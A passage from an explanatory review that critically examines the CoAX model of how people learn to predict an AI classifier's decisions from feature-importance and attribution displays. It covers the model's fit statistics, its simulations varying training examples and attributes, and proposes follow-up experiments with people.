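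The published standard deviations cast further doubt on these averages. For sensitivity to distance, they are between 31 and 36, but values within the search range of 1 to 40 cannot have a standard deviation much above 19.5. Most of the other standard deviations are also too large for their search ranges. Either the ranges or the standard deviations must be wrong, so the paper does not reliably show how much people differ.

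The fitted thresholds are also hard to interpret because the researchers do not give the unit of time. With a decay rate of 0.5, the average thresholds mean that a memory drops out at an age of between 96 and 190. If age is measured in trials, a typical person would not lose a single case, because each session had only 46 trials. If it is measured in seconds, most of the training instances would be gone before the end of the first test. In the simulations, accuracy was lower with more forgetting and higher with greater sensitivity to distance or to the scores.

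Guessing was the best-fitting strategy for 14.2 per cent of participants. These people were not necessarily careless, because guessing might also fit best for someone who switched strategies halfway through or used one that CoAX does not include.

CoAX does not explain why a person uses a particular strategy. It only identifies the strategy afterwards, by fitting the model to the person's answers. In the companion model CoXAM, Bin Rawshan and colleagues made simulated people choose a strategy by weighing accuracy against time.

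### Does CoAX fit people better than simpler models?

The researchers compared CoAX with three standard machine learning models: a decision tree, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour model. The nearest-neighbour model finds the most similar training instances and predicts their most common label, much like CoAX without fading memories.

Each of these baselines learned from the same 10 training instances as the participant, with the AI's outputs as the right answers. The researchers then adjusted a couple of settings, such as the number of neighbours, to match the participant's own answers. When people had explanations, the baselines for that test also took the scores as inputs.

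The table shows the average error per answer, followed by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Lower is better for both. The figures for guessing are calculated, and the rest are from Bin Rawshan and colleagues.

| | No explanation (NLL / BIC) | Importance display (NLL / BIC) | Attribution display (NLL / BIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.61 / 27.7 | 0.60 / 27.4 | 0.58 / 26.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.58 / 26.7 | 0.59 / 27.0 | 0.46 / 22.3 |
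| Neural network | 0.61 / 27.7 | 0.60 / 27.4 | 0.43 / 21.3 |
| CoAX | 0.47 / 26.0 | 0.38 / 25.8 | 0.31 / 25.7 |
| Guessing | 0.69 / 25.0 | 0.69 / 25.0 | 0.69 / 25.0 |

CoAX had the lowest average error for every type of explanation. An error of 0.31 means it typically gave a probability of about 0.73 to the answer a person chose, compared with 0.65 for the neural network. The advantage was largest with the importance display, where the probabilities were 0.68 for CoAX and 0.55 for the best baseline.

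But a model with more adjustable settings can match a person's answers more closely even if it is wrong about how they think. BIC therefore adds a penalty for each setting. *Modality independent or modality specific?*, a study of how people judge their own confidence, gives the formula for a single participant:

BIC = −2 ln(L) + z ln(n)

L is the probability the model assigns to all the person's answers together, z is the number of settings, and n is the number of trials. With 18 answers, each setting adds ln(18), or about 2.89. An extra setting is therefore worth including only if it lowers the average error by more than 0.08 per answer.

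The published figures imply two settings for each baseline. For CoAX, they imply about three with no explanation, four with the importance display and five with the attribution display. The calculation for the attribution display is:

- **CoAX:** 36 × 0.31 + 5 × 2.89 ≈ 25.6 (25.7 in the paper, because of rounding)
- **Neural network:** 36 × 0.43 + 2 × 2.89 ≈ 21.3

By BIC, the neural network and nearest neighbours describe people who saw attribution displays better than CoAX does. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that the baselines "do not model individual decisions as closely as CoAX", which is true when fit is measured by error, but not when it is measured by BIC in this condition.

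However, this result depends on counting five settings, and the paper lists only three for adding up attributions: the number of attributes, the retrieval threshold and the sensitivity to scores. With three, CoAX's BIC would be about 19.8, better than any baseline. The researchers do not explain the other two. They may be a penalty for choosing among several strategies, but in this condition people who could see the display could apparently be matched with only one strategy.

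A more troubling problem is that CoAX's average BIC is higher than that of guessing for all three types of explanation. Guessing has no settings, so its BIC is 36 × 0.693, or about 25.0. The researchers say they chose the strategy with the lowest BIC for each person, with guessing as one of the options. If so, no person's chosen strategy should have a BIC above 25.0, and neither should the average. The researchers must therefore have counted settings differently for the table than when choosing strategies, or penalised guessing in some way they do not mention.

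The errors still suggest that CoAX captures something about how people answer, especially with importance displays. But BIC only roughly corrects for a model's flexibility, particularly with 18 answers per fit. A stronger test would be to fit the model to a person's first session and predict their answers in the second. The researchers have the data for this test but don't report doing it.

### Matching the average person

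Bin Rawshan and colleagues also simulated participants using the fitted settings and mix of strategies, and compared their correctness with that of real people. The averages correlated at 0.988. The table shows how many percentage points the simulated participants scored above or below the real ones.

| | Adult Income | Forest Cover | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution display, visible | −6.9 | +1.7 | −2.9 |
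| Attribution display, hidden | −6.3 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| Importance display, visible | −2.7 | +2.9 | +0.4 |
| Importance display, hidden | −4.4 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| No explanation | −7.9 | −2.2 | +3.5 |

On Forest Cover and Wine Quality, the gaps average less than two points. On Adult Income, CoAX underestimates people's performance in every condition, by an average of almost six points. An error like this may not show up in a correlation, because a model that was ten points too low in every condition could still correlate perfectly with the human results.

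One likely reason is that CoAX starts with an empty memory, without people's prior knowledge about incomes. The gap was largest for people who never had explanations, which fits this idea. However, it was nearly as large for people who could see the attribution display and needed little prior knowledge.

CoAX also makes some errors about individual strategies that don't show up in the averages. On wines, real people who had studied the importance display and were matched to the strategy of adding up remembered influences were significantly less accurate than those who could see the attribution display. Simulated people using the same strategy showed no such significant drop. CoAX seems to make this kind of reasoning from memory too easy, at least for wines.

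The baselines also failed to match people's average accuracy. Without explanations in the test, the nearest-neighbour model and the neural network were more accurate than people. With the attribution display, all three baselines were less accurate than people, even though two of them had better BICs than CoAX. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the baselines could not efficiently learn to add up the scores from so few cases, whereas CoAX has that rule built in.

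*Building Human-Like Artificial Agents* (Gonzalez, 2023) argues that researchers should judge models of human decisions person by person, on several measures, and on the process as well as the outcome. Researchers have compared CoAX with individual answers and group averages, but its account of the process is still based mainly on what 20 students said aloud. Asking some online participants to explain a few of their answers would show whether they used the strategies that CoAX assigned to them.

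## Simulated experiments on the number of examples and attributes

Everyone in the CoAX user study had ten training instances per session and saw five attributes. To test other numbers, Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave the same task to simulated participants. One experiment varied the number of training instances from 1 to 13, and another varied the number of attributes from 1 to 9. A third compared different ways of calculating the scores in the displays.

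Each condition had 100 simulated participants, who trained and took the tests the same way as the real ones. The researchers gave them the mix of strategies and settings estimated from people's answers.

The experiments used the wine and forest datasets but not the income dataset, and the researchers do not say why. CoAX had matched people worst on incomes, probably because it has no prior knowledge of the subject. Omitting that dataset avoids the problem, but the experiments then give no predictions for subjects people already know something about.

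The simulations also used different software from the user study. Their AI models were all neural networks, and the scores in the first two experiments came from SHAP. In the user study, the wine scores came from LIME, and the forest model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. There are therefore no human results to check either simulated combination of model and scores against.

### The main results

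The paper shows the sizes of the effects only in charts, and its text describes their directions:

| Visible during the test | More training instances | More attributes |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Correctness rises, then levels off | Correctness falls |
| Importance display | Correctness is higher than with no explanation | Correctness falls less |
| Attribution display | Correctness is high from the start and stays flat | Correctness rises |

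These descriptions are of the wine results. The researchers put the forest results in an appendix without discussing how they differ.

Some differences between wines and forests are likely, judging by the earlier simulations that the researchers compared with people, which used five attributes and ten training instances. Simulated participants who never saw an explanation were right 65 per cent of the time on wines and 56 per cent on forests. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so correctness on forests could not fall much as attributes were added. The attribution display also made a much bigger difference on forests, where simulated participants who could see it were right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent on wines. But those simulations used the original AI models and scores, so the new curves may not match these figures.

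### Why more training instances help

Without an explanation, most simulated participants predict by comparing the new case with cases they remember. With more training instances, they are more likely to remember a similar case and can more easily tell which attributes separate the two types.

Much of the early rise may have a simpler cause. A simulated participant that has seen one wine, labelled Type 2, has only Type 2 memories, so it will answer Type 2 every time. If the types are equally common, it will be right about half the time, and after two wines there is still a 50 per cent chance that both had the same label.

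Suppose that simulated participants are right 65 per cent of the time once they have seen both types, and that extra cases do not help them after that. (The 65 per cent is an assumption, and the rest follows from it.) Average correctness would still rise and level off:

| Training instances | Chance of having seen only one type | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 57.5% |
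| 3 | 25% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 6% | 64.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 65.0% |

This would not happen if the researchers made sure the first few cases included both types, but they do not mention doing so. Also, the screen offers two answers, so a sensible person who has seen a single Type 2 wine knows that Type 1 wines exist and will probably choose Type 1 for a wine that looks very different. CoAX may therefore underestimate how well people do after one or two cases.

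### Why the benefit levels off

Once a person remembers a fairly similar wine of each type, another example adds little. Forgetting could also limit the benefit of more examples if old ones fade below the threshold for recall as new ones arrive.

A simulated participant also has only one strategy. If it matches wines on the wrong two attributes, more cases may lead it to choose better attributes, but it can't switch to a different way of reasoning, as people can. One student in the interviews, for example, used the importance display a lot at first, then decided towards the end that it did not make sense.

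The levelling-off is therefore weak evidence that people stop learning within 13 cases. In the assembly-line game, one player kept making costly mistakes until around round 45. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people needed about seven practice lines to do clearly better than chance, even with perfectly placed highlighting. The right number of training instances probably depends on the model people are trying to predict, and the simulations covered only two models.

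### Why the attribution results are flat

The flat line for the attribution display follows from how CoAX works. A simulated participant who can see the display adds up the bars, which already show which type each attribute supports. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of training instances, so changing that number can't change the result.

This may be realistic for people who already know how to read the bars, such as the online participants, who had passed a screening test on this. But the students in the interviews had to learn that adding up the bars gives the AI's answer. If some people need a few cases to work this out, their correctness would rise at first. CoAX cannot show such a rise because it assumes that everyone who sees an attribution display uses it properly from the first case.

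### Why more attributes could make prediction harder

Without explanations, simulated participants have to work out from a few cases which attributes matter. Some useless attributes will seem to matter by chance, as with the irrelevant cues described earlier.

If only alcohol affects the model's output, four of five attributes are useless, as are eight of nine. If each useless attribute has a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of looking informative, the chance that at least one does is 34 per cent with five attributes and 57 per cent with nine.

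More training instances should reduce this problem. In the invented wine example from the last section, the two types differ by two percentage points of alcohol on average. The table shows the chance that at least one useless attribute gets a larger t statistic than alcohol typically does, if the useless attributes are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Wines studied | Four useless attributes | Eight useless attributes |
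|---|---|---|
| Two of each type | 56% | 80% |
| Five of each type | 5% | 10% |

On these assumptions, the extra attributes do much more harm after four wines than after ten, so the effects of the number of examples and the number of attributes probably depend on each other. The researchers varied them in separate experiments, however. If the simulated participants had the usual ten training instances when the number of attributes changed, an attribute as informative as alcohol in this example would rarely be displaced by an extra one. A large fall in correctness would then suggest that the useful attributes were less informative than that, or that something else was also making the task harder.

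### How useless attributes mislead people who compare cases

Simulated participants who fix on a few attributes use about three on average and weight them equally. Even if they choose alcohol, any useless attributes they also choose can change which remembered wine seems most similar.

Suppose the new wine is Type 2 and the person remembers one wine of each type. The differences below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is the average squared difference, as in the CoAX formula.

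| | Remembered Type 1 wine | Remembered Type 2 wine |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in alcohol | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Difference in first useless attribute | 0 | 0.5 |
| Difference in second useless attribute | 0 | 0.5 |
| Distance using alcohol only | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Distance using all three attributes | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The person would correctly match the new wine with the Type 2 wine if they compared alcohol alone, but the Type 1 wine looks closer when they compare all three attributes.

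Machine learning programs that compare cases have the same weakness. The tutorial *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) warns that they are "very sensitive to irrelevant or redundant features", because every feature counts towards similarity. CoAX reduces this problem by using at most four attributes. But when it has more attributes to choose from, the useless ones it picks will tend to fit the training instances better by chance, so they may influence it more strongly towards the wrong answer later.

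Simulated participants who match wines on the attributes that an importance display marked have another difficulty once the display is gone. They remember only the marked attributes of each wine, and these can differ between wines. If they remember two per wine and the marked pairs were random, two wines would have the same pair 1 time in 10 with five attributes, but only 1 time in 36 with nine. The overlap would be greater in reality, because the same attributes will often matter for many wines. Still, with more attributes, a participant is more likely to compare the new wine with one old wine on alcohol and with another on pH.

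Irrelevant attributes do not always lower accuracy. *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (2012) describes artificial data on which programs did best when the overwhelming majority of the variables they used were irrelevant, and far worse when few were. This can happen when many variables are useful but weak, because strict selection throws out too many of them. Including irrelevant attributes is unlikely to help someone who considers at most four wine attributes.

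### Is this information overload?

Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that correctness falls when no explanation is shown "perhaps due to information overload". This is a reasonable guess about people, but the simulations can't support it if overload means that a crowded screen strains attention or memory.

In CoAX, extra attributes do not make memories fade faster, take up reading time or cause people to misread a value. The researchers feed the contents of the screen directly into the model and acknowledge that they leave out how people perceive a display. The limit of four attributes is the closest thing to a limited capacity, but stays the same however many attributes there are.

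The fall must therefore come from something else, such as choosing the wrong attributes, matching cases badly or facing a more complicated AI model. If the AI model stayed the same, one could still call the result overload, because accurate extra information would have lowered performance. But the remedy would be different, because someone looking at the wrong three of nine values may only need to know which ones matter, while someone overwhelmed by all nine may need a shorter list.

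An experiment with people could separate these causes by showing everyone the same nine attributes but telling half of them which ones the model mostly uses. If the people who are told do as well as people shown five attributes, the problem was choosing among the nine. If they still do worse, the crowded screen may be the cause.

The apartment-price experiments weakly support the first explanation, because just knowing that six of the eight attributes did not matter seemed to help people a little.

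### Why explanations change the result

An importance display helps people choose attributes, because a useless attribute should get a score near zero. People who match cases on the marked attributes can ignore a useless one. People who add up influences will give it little weight, even if they misremember which type it supports.

It makes sense that this only reduces the decline. The simulated participants used the same mix of strategies as the people in the user study, so a sizeable share of them ignored the display. The rest still had to remember the directions it left out.

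The attribution display also gives the directions. More surprisingly, correctness rises with the number of attributes. This may be because the bars explain the decision more completely.

The table shows how this could work for one wine, using invented attributes and scores. Positive scores support Type 2 and negative ones support Type 1. Together, the nine scores lower the model's starting value from 0.50 to 0.35, so the model outputs Type 1.

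| Attribute added | Score | Total so far | Answer from the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | +0.12 | +0.12 | Type 2 |
| Sulphates | +0.05 | +0.17 | Type 2 |
| Vinegar taint | −0.04 | +0.13 | Type 2 |
| pH | −0.03 | +0.10 | Type 2 |
| Sulphur dioxide | +0.02 | +0.12 | Type 2 |
| Density | −0.20 | −0.08 | Type 1 |
| Sugar | −0.06 | −0.14 | Type 1 |
| Citric acid | +0.02 | −0.12 | Type 1 |
| Salt | −0.03 | −0.15 | Type 1 |

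Someone who sees only the first five bars will get the wrong answer even if they add them correctly, but including the sixth bar gives the right answer.

CoAX allows simulated participants to use at most four attributes, even when adding up bars, but a longer display can still help them because it may include important attributes that a shorter one leaves out. The four largest of the nine scores are −0.20, +0.12, −0.06 and +0.05, which add up to −0.09 and give the right answer, while the four largest of the first five add up to +0.10 and give the wrong one.

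Real people might not benefit as much as simulated participants, who find the largest bars without effort and never misjudge their length. Seeing eight coefficients in the apartment-price experiments should also have helped people, but it seemed to hinder them, although the coefficients required multiplication, which bars don't.

### Did the AI model change?

The researchers write that they increased the "attributes shown in the instance", which suggests that only the display changed. They do not say whether they also retrained the AI model for each number of attributes, which would change what both curves mean.

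If only the display changed, the AI model would have used the same attributes throughout. A person who saw three of them would be missing some of the reasons for each decision, and the attribution bars would add up to only part of the total. This would explain why correctness rises as more attributes are shown with their attributions. The drop without explanations would be more striking, because people would be doing worse with more of the information that the model uses.

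If the researchers retrained the model each time, the fall is easier to explain. A model that uses only alcohol might be little more than a single cut-off, which is easy to learn from a few examples, while a model with nine attributes can combine them in many more ways. The rise with the attribution display is then harder to explain, because the bars would already cover everything the model uses, even with one attribute. The rise could still happen if models with more attributes were more confident, since CoAX answers more reliably when the total is further from zero.

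The screens from the user study do not settle the question, because the importance tutorial describes the "Others" row as the remaining factors "that influence the AI decision", while the attribution tutorial describes it as factors that the AI does not consider. Elsewhere, the paper lists five attributes for each dataset, so the researchers must have added at least four for these simulations. They do not name the added attributes or say in what order they added them.

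The results could depend heavily on whether the most useful attribute, alcohol, came first or last. If it came first, later attributes would mostly add distractions, but if it came ninth, people without explanations might suddenly do better at the end. Averaging over many random orders would avoid this problem.

### SHAP, LIME and gradient methods

The third experiment compared four methods of calculating scores. With each method, simulated participants did better with an attribution display than with an importance display, and better with either display than with no explanation.

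SHAP and LIME gave similar results, although LIME was less helpful in attribution displays. The researchers suggest this is because LIME describes the AI model less faithfully. That is plausible, since Baer and colleagues found that people predicted less accurately when the highlighting covered less of the right stretch. The comparison between SHAP and LIME is also cleaner in the simulation than in the CoAX user study, where the datasets with LIME and SHAP scores also differed in other ways.

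The other two methods use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an attribute changes slightly. Input Gradients uses only the gradient at the case itself and had the worst results. Integrated Gradients uses the gradients at all points on a straight path from a reference case to that case.

In an invented example, each extra percentage point of alcohol raises the probability of Type 2 by 0.15, up to 12 per cent alcohol. For a wine with 13 per cent, slightly more alcohol would not change the probability, so Input Gradients gives alcohol a score of zero. Integrated Gradients might start from a reference wine with 10 per cent. The slope is 0.15 for the first two-thirds of the path from 10 to 13 per cent and zero for the rest, which averages 0.10. Multiplying this by the difference of three percentage points gives 0.30, which is how much the extra alcohol raised the probability.

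Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and for the reference. CoAX favours methods with this property because its simulated participants add up the scores in an attribution display. People who look only at the longest bar might benefit less from this property.

### Predictions beyond the human data

The researchers estimated the settings from people who saw five attributes and ten training instances. Only the last few points in the training experiment exceed ten instances. The attribute experiment goes much further, ranging from one attribute to nearly twice as many as any participant saw.

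When only one attribute is displayed, a simulated participant that normally considers three can consider only that one. When nine are displayed, it still considers at most four. Real people might look at more attributes when more are displayed, or give up and look at only one. Nobody has measured this for the CoAX task.

Keeping the mix of strategies constant is an even stronger assumption. Suppose that people who use an importance display are right 75 per cent of the time and those who ignore it 60 per cent (invented figures). If 30 per cent ignore it, the average is 70.5 per cent. If showing nine bars raises the share who ignore it to 50 per cent, the average falls to 67.5 per cent, even though neither group got any worse. The CoAX simulations can't show a change like this.

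Bin Rawshan and colleagues' CoXAM model, from *Rules or Weights?*, might do better here because it can switch strategies, but the researchers don't report using it to predict how correctness changes with the number of attributes. They found that explanation size made no significant difference to people, but this neither confirms nor contradicts the CoAX curves because everyone saw the same six attribute values.

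The change of software is another problem because CoAX's answers depend on the units of the scores. The researchers fitted its settings to LIME scores and to SHAP scores for XGBoost, and SHAP scores for a neural network may have a different scale.

Simulating 100 participants per condition does not make up for any of this, because a larger sample only makes the model's own average more precise. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error is 1.5 points, and simulating 10,000 participants per condition would reduce it to 0.15. But on wines without explanations, CoAX already overestimated people's correctness by 3.5 points at the numbers of examples and attributes it was fitted to, so small differences between points on the curves mean little.

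Bin Rawshan and colleagues present the curves as hypotheses, but they also suggest that designers could use CoAX to find the best number of features to display. CoAX may help designers decide which displays to test first. Using it to choose the final design would be risky, because it leaves out the reading time, mistakes and fatigue that come with long displays.

### Testing the predictions with people

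No published study appears to have tested these curves with real people. In November 2026, Karolczak and Stefanowski were still calling for experiments on the size of explanations.

The closest recent work, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg et al., 2026), studies how to choose features that people understand. Participants rated statements about features such as a credit score, including whether they knew what the feature measured and whether it was fair to use it in a loan decision. These ratings could help designers avoid confusing features, but they do not measure whether people can predict the model's output. Rossberg et al. also suggest interviews to explore how the number of specialised terms affects explanations.

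Testing people on every combination from the simulations would be expensive. Nine attribute counts, three types of display and two datasets make 54 groups. If each group had 90 people, each paid the £9 that CoAX participants received, the payments alone would come to almost £44,000.

A smaller experiment could test the main prediction about attributes with four groups working on wines. Each group would see either five or nine attributes, and either no explanation or an attribution display. Assuming people's scores have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, 90 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. The experiment would need 360 people and £3,240 in payments, only slightly more than the original user study. The AI model would have to be the same in all four groups, so that any difference in correctness came from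 what people saw.
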